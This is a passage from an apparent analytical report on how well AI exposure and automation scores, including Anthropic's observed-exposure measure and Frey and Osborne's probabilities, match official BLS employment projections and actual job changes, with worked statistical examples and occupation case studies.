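Researchers can run every reasonable combination of these choices and publish the results together. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis, and a graph of the estimates in order of size is called a specification curve. Three definitions of decline, two kinds of weights, three time windows and two ways of handling changed codes already give 36 combinations. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalyses a social science study using 960 combinations.

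For a check of automation scores, a workable procedure would be:

1. Write down the claim, including the outcome and the date by which it should happen.
2. Choose one main analysis that fits the claim, and explain each choice.
3. List the reasonable alternatives, leaving out any that would test a different claim.
4. Publish the scores, the list of analyses and the rules for matching occupation codes before the employment data come out.
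5. Run everything on the list, and report the median, the range and the position of the main result, with a base rate wherever the analysis counts declines.
6. Say which choices change the conclusion.

*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), which compares countries, is a good model for the fifth step. Of its 200 estimates, 198 are negative. The median is −0.533, and the range is −1.513 to +0.097. The main estimate of −0.474 is slightly weaker than the median, so the headline figure isn't extreme. The study also avoids counting how many estimates are statistically significant. The 200 estimates reuse much of the same data, so the 198 negative results are much weaker evidence than negative results from 198 separate studies would be.

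The charts in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) offer a useful format for the sixth step. They show the estimates for each of several published papers and mark, below each estimate, which options it used for the three choices that most often overturned the result. A reader can then see, for example, whether a finding depends on one time window.

Yin and Ogut varied the outcome among employment, labour-force participation and wages, and ran their estimates with and without 2020–21. They concluded that these choices affected the estimates less than the source of the AI usage data behind a score did. A full set of results should therefore vary the score as well as the definition of decline.

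Researchers can easily set their analysis in advance for future outcomes, such as employment in 2035, but most checks use data that already exist. In those cases, researchers can choose their definitions using one period and apply them unchanged to another. For instance, someone who settled on a definition of decline after studying 2008–18 could apply it to the same occupations over 2018–28, with the same weights and rules for changed codes.

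## Do exposure scores agree with official projections, and is the agreement independent?

Nobody can yet check an AI exposure score against employment in 2034, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has already published projections for that year. In March 2026, Anthropic compared its measure of observed exposure with those projections and found that BLS expects slightly weaker growth in occupations where people use Claude for more of the work. The result depends on which AI platform supplies the usage data, and the projections are less independent of exposure scores than Anthropic suggests.

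### How Anthropic measures observed exposure

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory built the score starting from Eloundou and colleagues' task ratings. A task is rated 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic counts a task as covered if its rating is above 0 and people use Claude for it often enough in their work. A covered task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if a person works on it with Claude. An occupation's coverage is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

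Suppose workers spend 40% of their time on a task that Claude does automatically, 30% on a task they do with Claude, and 30% on tasks nobody uses Claude for. The task they do with Claude counts at half weight, so coverage is 40% + 15% + 0%, or 55%.

Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, and data entry keyers have 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, are in occupations with zero coverage. Actual use is far below the technical ratings. In computer and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but actual use of Claude covers 33%.

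### A small difference in projected growth

In an employment-weighted regression, Massenkoff and McCrory found that each additional 10 percentage points of coverage was associated with 0.6 points less growth in BLS's projections for 2024–34. At that rate, computer programmers, who have 75% coverage, would have projected growth about 4.5 points lower over the decade, or less than half a point a year, than an occupation with no coverage.

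Anthropic calls the relationship between coverage and projected growth "slight". When Yin and Ogut reran the regression, projected growth was 0.70 points lower for each additional standard deviation of coverage, with a standard error of 0.18, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. But if that is an ordinary standard error, the correlation is only about −0.14, and coverage accounts for about 2% of the variation in projected growth.

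One large occupation may account for much of the slope. Customer service representatives have the second-highest coverage and held 2.8 million of the 170 million US jobs in 2024. BLS projected that their employment would fall by 5.5% while total employment grew by 3.1%. If coverage averages 12% across all workers, with a standard deviation between 12 and 20 percentage points, leaving out customer service representatives would reduce the slope by at least a quarter, and possibly by nearly all of it. This calculation is rough, but it is a good reason to run the regression without them.

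Anthropic found no relationship with projected growth when it used the Eloundou ratings alone. One likely reason is that the ratings are almost the same for computer work (94%) and office work (90%), but BLS expected employment to grow by 10.1% in computer and mathematical occupations and to fall by 3.9% in office and administrative support. The match with the projections must therefore come from the usage data and the extra weight for automation that Anthropic added to the ratings.

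### Exposed jobs with and without a degree

Michael Horrigan and Erik Vasilauskas of the Upjohn Institute, a US centre for employment research, made another comparison with the 2024–34 projections. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026), they assessed 2,087 work activities and divided occupations into four groups by exposure. BLS projects growth in all four groups. Within the most exposed group, the projections differ greatly by the education that a job usually requires:

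| Usual entry requirement, most exposed group | Projected growth, 2024–34 |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 7.2% |
| Some college or an associate's degree | −4.2% |
| High school diploma or less | −3.6% |

The 11-point gap between the top two rows is more than twice the 4.5-point gap in Anthropic's regression between the highest and lowest coverage. A high exposure score is therefore a poor guide to whether BLS expects an occupation to grow or shrink.

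The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* reports that Horrigan and Vasilauskas had found a similar split in the 2023–33 projections. BLS expected employment to grow in some exposed occupations, including accountants, engineers and information security analysts, and to shrink in others, including data entry and payroll clerks. The institute suggests that AI helps professionals do their work but replaces routine clerical work. That may be right, but the projections are weak evidence for it because clerical employment was shrinking long before language models.

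### The result changes with the platform

Anthropic's score reflects the tasks that its own customers bring to Claude. Yin and Ogut measure how far a platform's users differ from the workforce with a ratio for each occupation:

ψ = occupation's share of the platform's conversations ÷ its share of employment

A ratio ψ of 1 means that an occupation is as common on the platform as in the workforce. For computer and mathematical occupations, ψ is about 9.5 on the consumer version of Claude and 15 on the enterprise version. For transportation and material moving, it is about 0.02 on both. Yin and Ogut model a platform's score as true exposure multiplied by ψ, plus an error for users' unusual choice of tasks, plus random noise, so a regression on such a score partly measures who uses the platform. More conversations from the same users would make the score more precise but wouldn't remove this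 bias.

To correct for it, Yin and Ogut divide each score by ψ, which reduces the difference in projected growth from 0.70 to 0.38 points. The correction may go too far. It raises the scores of large occupations with few Claude users, so customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers rank highest. Dividing by ψ makes sense if a score rises in proportion to the number of conversations. But Anthropic's coverage is a share of working time, and once a task has enough use to count as covered, further conversations add little or nothing. The drop to 0.38 shows that the result is sensitive to who uses Claude, but 0.38 isn't necessarily the better estimate.

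Yin and Ogut also replaced Anthropic's score with other measures of AI use and related each one to the same projections:

| Measure of AI use | Difference in projected growth per standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's score | −0.70 points | 0.18 |
| Anthropic's score, reweighted to the workforce | −0.38 | 0.17 |
| Microsoft Copilot score | −1.50 | 0.24 |
| Consumer Claude conversations, December 2024 | +0.43 | 0.34 |
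| Consumer Claude conversations, February 2026 | −0.68 | 0.29 |
| Enterprise Claude conversations, February 2026 | +0.34 | 0.36 |
| ChatGPT use | +1.74 | 0.14 |
| Use at work reported in a survey | +1.67 | 0.46 |

The sign of the relationship between exposure scores and official projections depends on the exposure measure, and for consumer Claude it changed within 14 months. Over the same period, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of its exposure ranking, so many of them would have gained or lost an at-risk label based on the top quarter.

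These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the measures differ in more than which users they cover. The Claude rows use each occupation's share of conversations and do not account for whether AI could do the occupation's tasks. The ChatGPT data cover only five broad groups, and repeating five values across more than a thousand rows makes the standard error much too small. The survey covers 270 occupations, while Anthropic's score covers 756.

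BLS expects faster growth in occupations where more workers say they use AI, and this survey result is still informative because it doesn't depend on any platform's customers. Professionals use AI heavily, and BLS expects many professional occupations to grow. If Anthropic's score reflects something that leads to job losses, that is probably automated use rather than AI use in general. Anthropic could test this by calculating coverage separately for tasks that Claude automates and tasks that people do with its help.

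The choice of platform also affects how exposure scores relate to actual employment. Yin and Ogut built one version of Anthropic's score from consumer conversations and another from enterprise use, and related both to employment after 2022. Higher scores on the consumer version were associated with lower employment. Higher scores on the enterprise version were associated with higher employment, but those estimates were too small to distinguish from zero. Yin and Ogut recommend that researchers test their results with more than one platform and report a version reweighted to the workforce.

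### BLS's own exposure categories

In August 2026, BLS published its 2025–35 projections along with AI exposure categories for all 831 detailed occupations they cover. It based the categories on a combination of five outside sources. Three are theoretical: the scores of Felten and colleagues, those of Eloundou and colleagues, and a score by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate tasks by the Eloundou rules. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, reflect observed use. Microsoft's score is based on conversations with its assistant Copilot.

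BLS converted each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. For each occupation, it then took the median rank across the three theoretical sources and the median across the two usage sources, which is simply their average. BLS used a clustering algorithm to group occupations with similar pairs of medians into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Some sources lacked data for 75 occupations, so BLS estimated the missing ranks from the other sources and the occupation's major group.

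TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the highest category, "very high". "Very high" means high compared with other occupations, so this share doesn't show that AI can do most of the work in a quarter of occupations. The categories also don't distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them.

BLS warns that an exposure category "is not a forecast of employment growth or decline", and that low exposure doesn't make an occupation safe. Its guide to the categories doesn't give the average projected growth for each one. Projections can differ widely within a category. Customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, but BLS expects employment to fall by 5% for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4% for web developers.

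Researchers could easily calculate the averages, because BLS assigns a category to every detailed occupation it projects. But a match between the categories and the projections would be weak evidence about AI's effects, because BLS made both and has used some of the same exposure scores for each.

### Are the projections independent of the scores?

Anthropic says the match with BLS provides "some validation" because the projections are "independently derived". They are independent in the sense that BLS can't have copied the finished score, because it published the 2024–34 projections in August 2025, just over six months before Anthropic published the score.

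But BLS had already used other exposure scores to choose which occupations to research. *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a poster by BLS projections staff, describes how they used the Felten scores and later the Eloundou scores for this, and illustrates the approach with projections for 2024–34. The Eloundou scores also determine which tasks can count towards Anthropic's coverage.

BLS's overview of the 2024–34 projections confirms that AI affected them in particular. It names more than a dozen occupations in which BLS expected AI to limit demand for workers, including graphic designers, claims adjusters and customer service representatives. Customer service representatives matter most for Anthropic's regression. Under the same assumptions as before, if BLS had projected a 2.5% decline for them instead of 5.5%, the slope would have been about a tenth to a third smaller.

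BLS staff used the exposure scores to decide which occupations to research, not to calculate projections, and their research could raise a projection as well as lower it. BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects that AI will drive strong growth in computer and mathematical occupations, including 33.5% for data scientists. Since Claude users do a lot of computer work, adjustments like these probably weakened the match between the projections and Anthropic's score. If BLS had simply lowered its projections in line with the Eloundou scores, Anthropic would have found a relationship between the projections and those scores too.

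Exposure scores and official projections also respond to some of the same events. BLS expected chatbots to handle more customer enquiries, and Anthropic increasingly sees the main tasks of customer service representatives in requests that companies' software sends to Claude. The score and the projection will both be right if chatbots reduce the number of these jobs, and both wrong if firms use chatbots but still need as many people, so their agreement can't show which will happen.

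Exposure scores and official projections also both reflect past trends, especially for office work. Many office jobs involve routine handling of text and records, which made them suitable for older software and also makes them suitable for Claude. If official projections add as little to past trends as Anthropic reports, exposure scores that agree with the projections are mostly agreeing with those trends.

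### How much is a match worth?

A simple calculation shows how shared information weakens a match. Suppose a score has labelled an occupation at risk, and someone checks the label against a projection. The projection has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30%. If its errors are independent of the score's, a projected decline multiplies the odds that the occupation will decline by

0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.3

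Now suppose that the projection simply copies the score half the time. When it copies, it always shows a decline for an occupation labelled at risk, whatever will happen. The recall for these occupations rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85, but the false-positive rate rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65. A match then multiplies the odds by only

0.85 ÷ 0.65 = 1.3

The table shows how the probability of decline changes after a match if it was 50% beforehand.

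| How often the projection copies the score | A match multiplies the odds by | Probability of decline after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.3 | 70% |
| A quarter of the time | 1.6 | 62% |
| Half the time | 1.3 | 57% |
| Three quarters of the time | 1.1 | 53% |
| Always | 1.0 | 50% |

Copying the score into the projection makes matches more common and less informative. A mismatch remains just as informative, because it can only occur when the projection wasn't copied. As long as copying doesn't always happen, a mismatch lowers the probability from 50% to 30%.

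BLS doesn't literally copy scores, and nobody knows how much information the projections and Anthropic's score share. The example also assumes that copying is equally likely for every occupation, but BLS concentrated its AI research on occupations with high exposure scores. A match is therefore probably least informative for those occupations, which are the ones people most want to know about.

### Separating shared information from confirmation

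Researchers could start by comparing the score with projections that BLS made before language models became widely known. The 2019–29 set would work better than the 2023–33 set, since it predates ChatGPT and leaves out the pandemic. The 2023–33 set is too recent because BLS had already included effects of AI in it, as Machovec and colleagues describe.

If Anthropic's score matched the 2019–29 projections as closely as the 2024–34 ones, BLS's recent research on AI could not be the main reason for the match. But that wouldn't confirm that the score measures AI's effects. BLS made the older projections before ChatGPT was released, so a close match with them would suggest that the score mostly identifies occupations that were already expected to do badly.

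Researchers could also test whether the score is related to the change between the two sets of projections. If BLS lowered its projections most for occupations with high coverage, the score would match something BLS had learned or reconsidered since 2019. Some of that would probably be its research on AI, but it would also include the effects of the pandemic and changes in the wider economy.

Controlling for past growth would show whether the score adds anything to existing trends:

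projected growth = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × past growth + error

If *b* falls close to zero once past growth is included, the original match came mainly from the trend. This could easily happen with a relationship as weak as Anthropic's. For example, if past growth had a correlation of 0.7 with projected growth and −0.2 with coverage, then coverage and projected growth would have a correlation of −0.14 even if coverage contributed nothing of its own. Yin and Ogut's figures imply a correlation of about that size.

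Comparing occupations within the same major group would be another useful check, because the relationship might come almost entirely from the contrast between office work and everything else. If BLS also expected the most exposed office occupations to lose more jobs than the least exposed ones, a general decline in office work couldn't explain the difference.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a table of the factors behind its projections, so researchers could isolate the effect of its own AI research by leaving out the occupations whose projections it adjusted because of AI. But leaving them out would also remove many of the most exposed occupations and leave little variation in the score to study. If BLS published its projections both with and without the AI adjustments, researchers could test the score against the unadjusted figures for every occupation and see how much of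 the match the adjustments had created.

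## What can explain a disagreement between a score and a projection?

An exposure score and an official projection can disagree about an occupation and both be right, because the score describes what machines can do and the projection estimates how many people will have the job. If one is wrong, the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Such disagreements have six common explanations, and researchers can look for evidence of each.

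| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The score misjudges the technology | Machines turn out to do far more or far less of the work than the score implies |
| The projection lags behind the technology | Employment falls faster than projected, and later projections move towards the score |
| Growing demand offsets substitution | Output grows while the occupation's labour per unit of output falls |
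| Something other than automation reduces the job | The decline began before the technology arrived, or the work continues abroad |
| The horizons differ | The decline comes after the projection's final year |
| One title covers different jobs | Only some of the jobs under the title decline, or their tasks move to another title |

Several explanations can apply at once, but the direction of the disagreement rules some out. Growing demand can explain why an occupation with a high score is projected to grow, but not why one with a low score is projected to shrink. Offshoring can explain the decline but not the growth.

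Broad occupational titles can cause disagreement because they group jobs that differ in how easily they can be automated. In the BLS study of 27 occupations, Handel notes that some estimates count three million drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks. Only 1.7 million of them drive heavy trucks, and some of those drive cement mixers and never work the long highway routes that suit the technology best. Similarly, only about 20% of stockers and order fillers work in warehousing, where robots have spread furthest.

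### Industry growth and staffing patterns

The main way to choose between these explanations is to split an occupation's change in employment into two parts. The first is the growth of the industries that employ it, which BLS says is the main factor in an occupation's growth. The second is the change in staffing patterns, meaning the occupation's share of each industry's jobs.

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 jobs, all in one industry. The industry's employment grows by 20%, and the occupation's share of it falls by 15%, for example from 10% to 8.5%. Employment in the occupation is then

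100,000 × 1.20 × 0.85 = 102,000

If its share had not changed, the occupation would have had 120,000 jobs. Industry growth added 20,000 jobs, and the fall in the occupation's share removed 18,000. If machines caused that fall, a high automatability score was right about substitution, even though employment rose by 2%. When the industry grows by 20%, the occupation loses jobs only if its share falls by more than a sixth.

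For an occupation in several industries, the same calculation becomes a sum:

change in jobs = Σᵢ (old share × change in industry employment) + Σᵢ (change in share × new industry employment)

The size of each effect depends slightly on which is calculated first. If the staffing change comes first in the example, it removes 15,000 jobs and industry growth adds 17,000, so researchers should say which order they used.

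Radiologists are a real case of this kind. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a poor outlook for radiology jobs within five to ten years, because software was becoming good at reading medical images. Handel's figures from the American Medical Association show that the number of radiologists treating patients rose by 30% between 2000 and 2019, while the number of all doctors treating patients rose by 34%. Radiologists' share of these doctors fell from 4.39% to 4.26%. Growth in medicine accounts for the whole increase in radiologists, but it wasn't hiding much replacement of radiologists by software, because their share hardly changed. Payment rules and retirements could also explain a fall that small. The figures end in 2019, too early to judge a prediction about the 2020s.

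### Why the staffing part is the better comparison

A score concerns an occupation's tasks. An ageing population can make hospitals grow, but that doesn't affect whether machines can do a hospital clerk's work. Researchers should therefore check whether occupations with higher scores lose more of their share of employment within the same industry. They can calculate this from BLS's National Employment Matrix, which covers both the starting year and the projected year.

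The staffing part still isn't a pure measure of automation, partly because shares must add up to 100%. Suppose an industry employs 50 clerks and 50 technicians, and machines replace 25 of the clerks. The technicians' share rises from 50% to 67%, even though the number of technicians hasn't changed. If AI instead halved the labour needed from every occupation in the industry, no share would change, and the whole effect would show up as lower industry employment. Jobs per unit of output would be a better measure where researchers have the data.

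Automation can also affect the industry part. In Handel's example, machines lower warehouse costs, which lowers retail prices and increases online shopping. Total warehouse employment can then grow even though each warehouse needs fewer people.

The staffing part of a projection is the most relevant to compare with a score, but it is also the least independent, because it reflects AI research that BLS used exposure scores to help direct. Staffing changes that have actually happened don't have this problem.

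### BLS's list of reasons

In table 1.12, BLS lists its reasons for expecting an occupation's share to rise or fall. The 2024–34 edition sorts these reasons into five types. "Capital/labor substitution" means machines take over work, and "productivity change" usually means fewer people can produce the same output. "Occupational substitution" means workers with other titles take over the tasks, and "sourcing change" means the work moves to outside firms. The fifth type is "demand change".

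Researchers can use the reasons BLS gives for its projections to check whether a match or a mismatch has anything to do with technology. For example, a score for language models might agree with the projected fall in embalmers' share of jobs at funeral businesses, but BLS expects that fall because more people are choosing cremation.

The table gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it can't show how much of a decline BLS attributes to AI. Some entries also mix causes. For example, BLS expects compensation and benefits managers to lose share because firms will outsource their work or automate it with software, but doesn't say how much each matters. A missing entry doesn't mean that technology will have no effect, since BLS adjusts its projections only where it finds convincing evidence.

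### Customer service representatives

The best explanation for a disagreement can change quickly. For example, customer service representatives and computer programmers both had very low automation probabilities in 2022, but four years later they were at the top of Anthropic's ranking of observed exposure.

| | Customer service representatives | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Projected change, 2008–18 | +17.7% | −2.9% |
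| Actual change, 2008–18 | +32.0% | −41.3% |
| Projected change, 2019–29 | −2.0% | −9.4% |
| Xu and colleagues' probability, 2022 | 0.1% | 8.15% |
| Rank in Anthropic's observed exposure, 2026 | Second | First |
| Projected change, 2025–35 | −5% | −7.3% |

The number of customer service representatives grew by 720,000 in 2008–18, although firms were already using automated voice menus and moving call centres abroad. Anyone checking an automation-risk score of 0.1% against that growth would have judged the prediction successful.

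By 2022, the score conflicted with the BLS projection that the occupation would shrink by 2030. Xu and colleagues attributed this to a change in demand. They argued that machines are bad at the persuasion and dispute resolution the job requires, but that employment could fall anyway because "AI dialogue agents" would meet some customers' basic needs. However, a chatbot that answers a customer's question is doing a representative's work, and BLS classes the same development as capital/labor substitution in its 2024–34 table, where it expects computers to handle more customer enquiries as speech and language processing improves. The simplest explanation is that the score was wrong about the technology, or at least about how it was about to improve. The expert labels behind the score came from studies published in 2013 and 2018, before chatbots could hold a useful conversation.

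BLS may also have projected too small a loss of customer service jobs. According to the Daily Herald, BLS's occupational survey recorded a loss of 130,180 of these jobs, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. BLS had projected a loss of about 150,000 for the whole of 2024–34. The survey's estimates combine three years of data, so some of the recorded fall probably happened before that year.

In the household survey, most of the fall came in 2024. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 2,157,000 full-time representatives in 2023, 1,936,000 in 2024 and 1,928,000 in 2025. The number fell by 11% in two years but was still above the 2021 figure of 1,863,000, so part of the fall may just have reversed a post-pandemic rise. Data on enquiries would help to separate the causes. If representatives per enquiry fell while enquiries held steady,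 substitution would be the likely cause. If enquiries fell too, weaker demand or better self-service websites could explain some of the decline.

### Computer programmers and web developers

Programmers' low automation score can be right despite the steep decline in their employment, because the score doesn't measure whether employers will hire programmers in another country. BLS attributed the further decline it projected for 2019–29 mostly to offshoring, which may also explain much of the fall in 2008–18. The occupation had already lost 30% of its jobs in 1999–2009, long before language models could write code.

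Some of the lost jobs may also have gone to people with a different title. Between 2008 and 2018, the number of programmers fell by 176,400, while employment in the two software engineering occupations rose by about 456,000. The three occupations together grew by 21%, about three times as fast as total employment. BLS now expects programmers to lose share in computer systems design firms because other computer workers are taking over their tasks, and in other industries because their work is being automated. Researchers would see growth in 2008–18 if they merged programmers with software developers, but one of the steepest declines in the economy if they kept them separate.

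BLS has also repeatedly underestimated the decline in the number of programmers. It projected a fall of 9.4% between 2019 and 2029, from 213,900 to 193,800, but its count for 2025 is only 110,800, 48% fewer than in 2019. Changes in job classification may have contributed to this fall. BLS now projects a further fall of 7.3% by 2035. Its past errors are a good reason to expect a larger fall, but they aren't evidence that AI will cause it, since offshoring and other causes probably contributed to the earlier declines.

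The low score for programmers looked defensible for 2008–18 only because nobody had yet built machines that could automate programming tasks. By 2026, programmers ranked first in observed exposure, so the score was wrong about the technology.

Xu and colleagues gave web developers and software programmers as an example of occupations too similar to keep as separate training examples. TechInformed reports that BLS expects employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4% by 2035, but expects customer service, which is in the same exposure category, to lose 141,800 jobs.

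The projected growth for web developers is close to the 3.5% that BLS expects for all jobs, and the 2024–34 table has no entry for them. This suggests that BLS mostly projected growth in the industries that employ web developers, without expecting a large change in staffing. BLS did expect a large change in staffing for customer service. The difference between the two projections may therefore reflect where BLS found convincing evidence more than what AI will do.

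The score and the projection could also disagree because cheaper websites increase demand, or because web developers spend more time agreeing designs with clients as AI writes more of the code. BLS acknowledges that its exposure sources treat tasks as independent and ignore such bottlenecks. If demand is the explanation, each web developer should produce more websites while the number of web developers grows. If the projection is lagging, their share of jobs should start to fall, and a later edition of the BLS table should have an entry for them.

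### Personal care aides

Frey and Osborne classed personal care aides, who help older and disabled people with daily tasks, as high risk in 2013. By 2018, employment in the occupation had nearly doubled. Ageing alone can't explain this growth, because the number of older people didn't nearly double in about five years. Researchers should therefore check whether all of the growth was real before concluding that the score failed.

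Reclassification could explain part of the increase. BLS's occupational survey leaves out private households, which employ many aides. If officials move an aide's job from a household to a care agency in their records, the survey counts the job for the first time even though nobody was hired. The boundary between these aides and home health aides is another source of error, and BLS now projects the two occupations together. A fair check would add up employment in both occupations, across households and agencies, for every year.

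Even if much of the growth was real, rising demand could have hidden substitution by machines, with care agencies needing fewer aides for each client. BLS's recent projections give no sign of this. BLS expects services for the elderly and disabled to add 625,400 jobs by 2035, more than any other detailed industry. In the 2024–34 table, it also expects aides to make up a larger share of workers in assisted-living facilities and private households, because more people will receive care at home.

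Because both parts of the split are positive, demand probably isn't masking automation. More likely, the score overrated the technology or has a longer horizon than BLS's projection. A rising share isn't conclusive, though, because aides could gain share by taking over work from nursing assistants even as machines took over some of the aides' own work. Hours of care per client would be a more direct test.

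### Clerical jobs

Scores and projections usually agree about clerical work, but we also need to explain why they agree. The table compares BLS's projections, as reported by TechInformed, with the average rate of decline that Handel's figures imply for 1999–2018.

| Occupation | Average change per decade, 1999–2018 | Projected change, 2025–35 | Causes that BLS gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | −58% | −34% | Other workers do their own typing; machine learning |
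| Telephone operators | −70% | −28% | Automated phone systems |
| Switchboard operators | −48% | −26% | Automated phone systems |
| Data entry keyers | −44% | −26% | AI, machine learning, mobile data capture, text recognition |

A language-model score that rates typists as highly exposed will match the projected decline in their jobs. But typists would probably keep losing jobs even without language models, because most office workers now type their own documents. Many automated phone systems are also much older than today's AI. These matches support the claim that machines and office software can replace clerical workers, but they are weak evidence for any score meant to measure something new.

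BLS expects all four occupations to shrink more slowly than they did before. The remaining jobs may be harder to automate, or BLS may be underestimating the decline, as it did with typists. When it reviewed its projections for 1995, BLS found that its analysts had correctly expected word-processing equipment to reduce the use of typists but had underestimated the reduction.

Telemarketers are an even clearer example of a score matching the change in employment when automation may not be the cause. They had Frey and Osborne's highest probability, 0.99, and their employment fell by 51% in 2008–18. BLS had projected a fall of only 11%, so the score seems to have been the better guide. But BLS attributes the decline mostly to caller ID and "do not call" registries, which let people opt out of sales calls. In its 2024–34 table, BLS gives the registry and digital marketing as reasons for further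 decline and doesn't mention automation. Machines may have been able to make the calls, as the score implied, but the fall in employment is poor evidence of that.

### Explaining away the misses

Each of these explanations is reasonable, so it is easy to use them selectively. Xu and colleagues name customer service representatives, computer programmers and quality inspectors as three declining occupations that their scores rated as safe. They suggest that such occupations may decline because of supply and demand. They don't ask whether supply and demand also explain some of their 22 matches, and they conclude that the comparison demonstrates that their method is effective.

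Some of the matches probably have other causes. If cashiers were among them, for example, that match was partly due to a change in demand, because BLS's more recent table attributes cashiers' falling share partly to online shopping.

Suppose that 3 of the 7 misses and 9 of the 22 matches had causes unrelated to automation. The recall then depends on which of them the researchers exclude:

| Occupations excluded | Matches | Declining occupations | Recall |
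|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 29 | 76% |
| The 3 misses only | 22 | 26 | 85% |
| The 3 misses and the 9 matches | 13 | 17 | 76% |

Excluding only the misses that have other causes raises recall by nine points, even though the score is no better. Excluding both the matches and the misses that have other causes leaves recall unchanged, because such causes are about equally common in the two groups in this example.

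Sceptics of automation can make the opposite mistake. Handel cites offshoring as a reason for the decline in programmers, call blocking for the decline in telemarketers, and online shopping for the decline in retail jobs. There is evidence for each, but someone who looks for other causes only when employment falls will never attribute a decline to AI. They should also ask whether an occupation that grew, such as customer service in 2008–18, would have grown faster without automation.

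It would be fairer for researchers to look up why each declining occupation shrank before seeing its score. They could use BLS's table to mark which declines involve machines or software, have a second person repeat the work, and report the recall with and without the other declines. They should do the same for growing occupations with high scores. They should count such an occupation as a case of demand offsetting substitution only if its output is growing and its labour per unit of output is falling. If its labour per unit of output hasn't fallen, the predicted substitution hasn't happened, and they should count the score as a miss for that period.

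## Did the scores published before ChatGPT predict later employment?

Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as easy to automate grew more slowly after 2013 than the ones rated as safe, but employment in the easy-to-automate group as a whole kept growing. The difference was small, and an older measure, how routine the work is, predicted it at least as well. The OECD found a larger gap across 21 countries, using its own scores.

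### Coelli and Borland's regressions

Coelli and Borland matched the 2013 probabilities with BLS survey figures for 701 of the 702 occupations, all except hunters and trappers. They ran several regressions of employment growth between 2013 and 2018, weighting each occupation by its 2013 employment.

| What the regression includes | Difference in growth linked to the score | p-value | Variation explained |
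|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk label | −3.5 points | 0.15 | 1.2% |
| Probability | −6.6 | 0.006 | 2.4% |
| Probability and job categories | −2.7 | 0.35 | 8.4% |
| Job categories only | | | 8.2% |
| Probability and routine task intensity | −1.6 | 0.70 | 5.4% |
| Routine task intensity only | | | 5.3% |

In the first regression, employment grew by an average of 10.9% in occupations below the 0.7 cut-off and about 7.4% in those above it. If being above or below the cut-off had no relation to growth, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time (p = 0.15). The second regression fits a line using the full probabilities, and on that line an occupation with a probability of 1 grows 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0. A slope that steep would rarely occur by chance.

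The full score and the high-risk label give similar results. The 6.6-point gap is between occupations with probabilities of 0 and 1, but the average probabilities of the high-risk occupations and the rest are probably only about 0.65 apart. Over that distance, the fitted line implies a gap of 4.3 points, close to the 3.5 points estimated with the label. The label's result is less conclusive mainly because splitting the scores into two groups discards information. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −8.2 to +1.2 points, so it doesn't contradict the result from the full score.

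One occupation, personal care aides, also has a large effect on this result. The survey covers roughly 130 million jobs, 48% of them in high-risk occupations, so 7.4% growth in those occupations means about 4.6 million extra jobs. Personal care aides account for about 0.9 million of these, some of which may reflect reclassification. Without the aides, the high-risk group would have grown by about 6%, and the gap would be nearly 5 points instead of 3.5.

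### What "no added value" means

The other regressions test whether the probabilities tell us anything that economists couldn't already have worked out from how routine an occupation is. Coelli and Borland sorted occupations into four categories:

- non-routine cognitive: managers, professionals and technicians
- routine cognitive: office and sales workers
- routine manual: production workers and machine operators
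- non-routine manual: protective, food, cleaning and personal services

Employment grew by about 1% in routine cognitive occupations and by 11% to 12% in each of the other categories. With controls for these categories, the regression mostly compares occupations within the same category, and the slope on the probability shrinks from 6.6 points to 2.7. Similarly, the probabilities add little to routine task intensity, an index that scores each occupation on a continuous scale. The index alone explains 5.3% of the variation in growth, and the two together explain 5.4%.

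So someone who already knew how routine an occupation was would have learned almost nothing more about its growth from Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The probabilities are informative, but they largely repeat the division between routine and non-routine work, since 81% of routine cognitive employment is in high-risk occupations, compared with 12% of non-routine cognitive employment. Atalay's finding that the probabilities improve on BLS's projections is consistent with this, because BLS could have underestimated the decline in routine office work.

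The vanishing slope calls for caution for two reasons. The estimate of 2.7 points is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −8.3 to +2.9, so the data can't rule out a sizeable extra effect. Also, machines would be expected to take over routine work, so controlling for routineness may remove part of the effect that the score is meant to capture. On the other hand, Frey and Osborne had written that existing frameworks "seem inadequate" for technology that goes beyond routine tasks. If their score picked up something newer, it should have separated growing from shrinking occupations within the four categories, but there is little sign that it did so between 2013 and 2018.

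Starting the comparison in 2010 doesn't make the score a better predictor of employment. The negative slope is 7.1 points over eight years, barely steeper than over five years, and it becomes slightly positive when the regression includes job categories.

Frey and Osborne considered manual dexterity a barrier to automation, yet their probabilities rise with it, so Coelli and Borland also checked whether this had made the predictions less accurate. They divided employment into thirds by how much perception and manipulation the work needs. Growth was 6.3 points lower in the bottom third than in the middle one, as expected if such work is hard to automate. It was also 2.7 points lower in the top third than in the middle one, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Controlling for these thirds steepens the slope on the probability only from 6.6 to 7.7 points, so the treatment of manual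 work probably explains little of the weak result.

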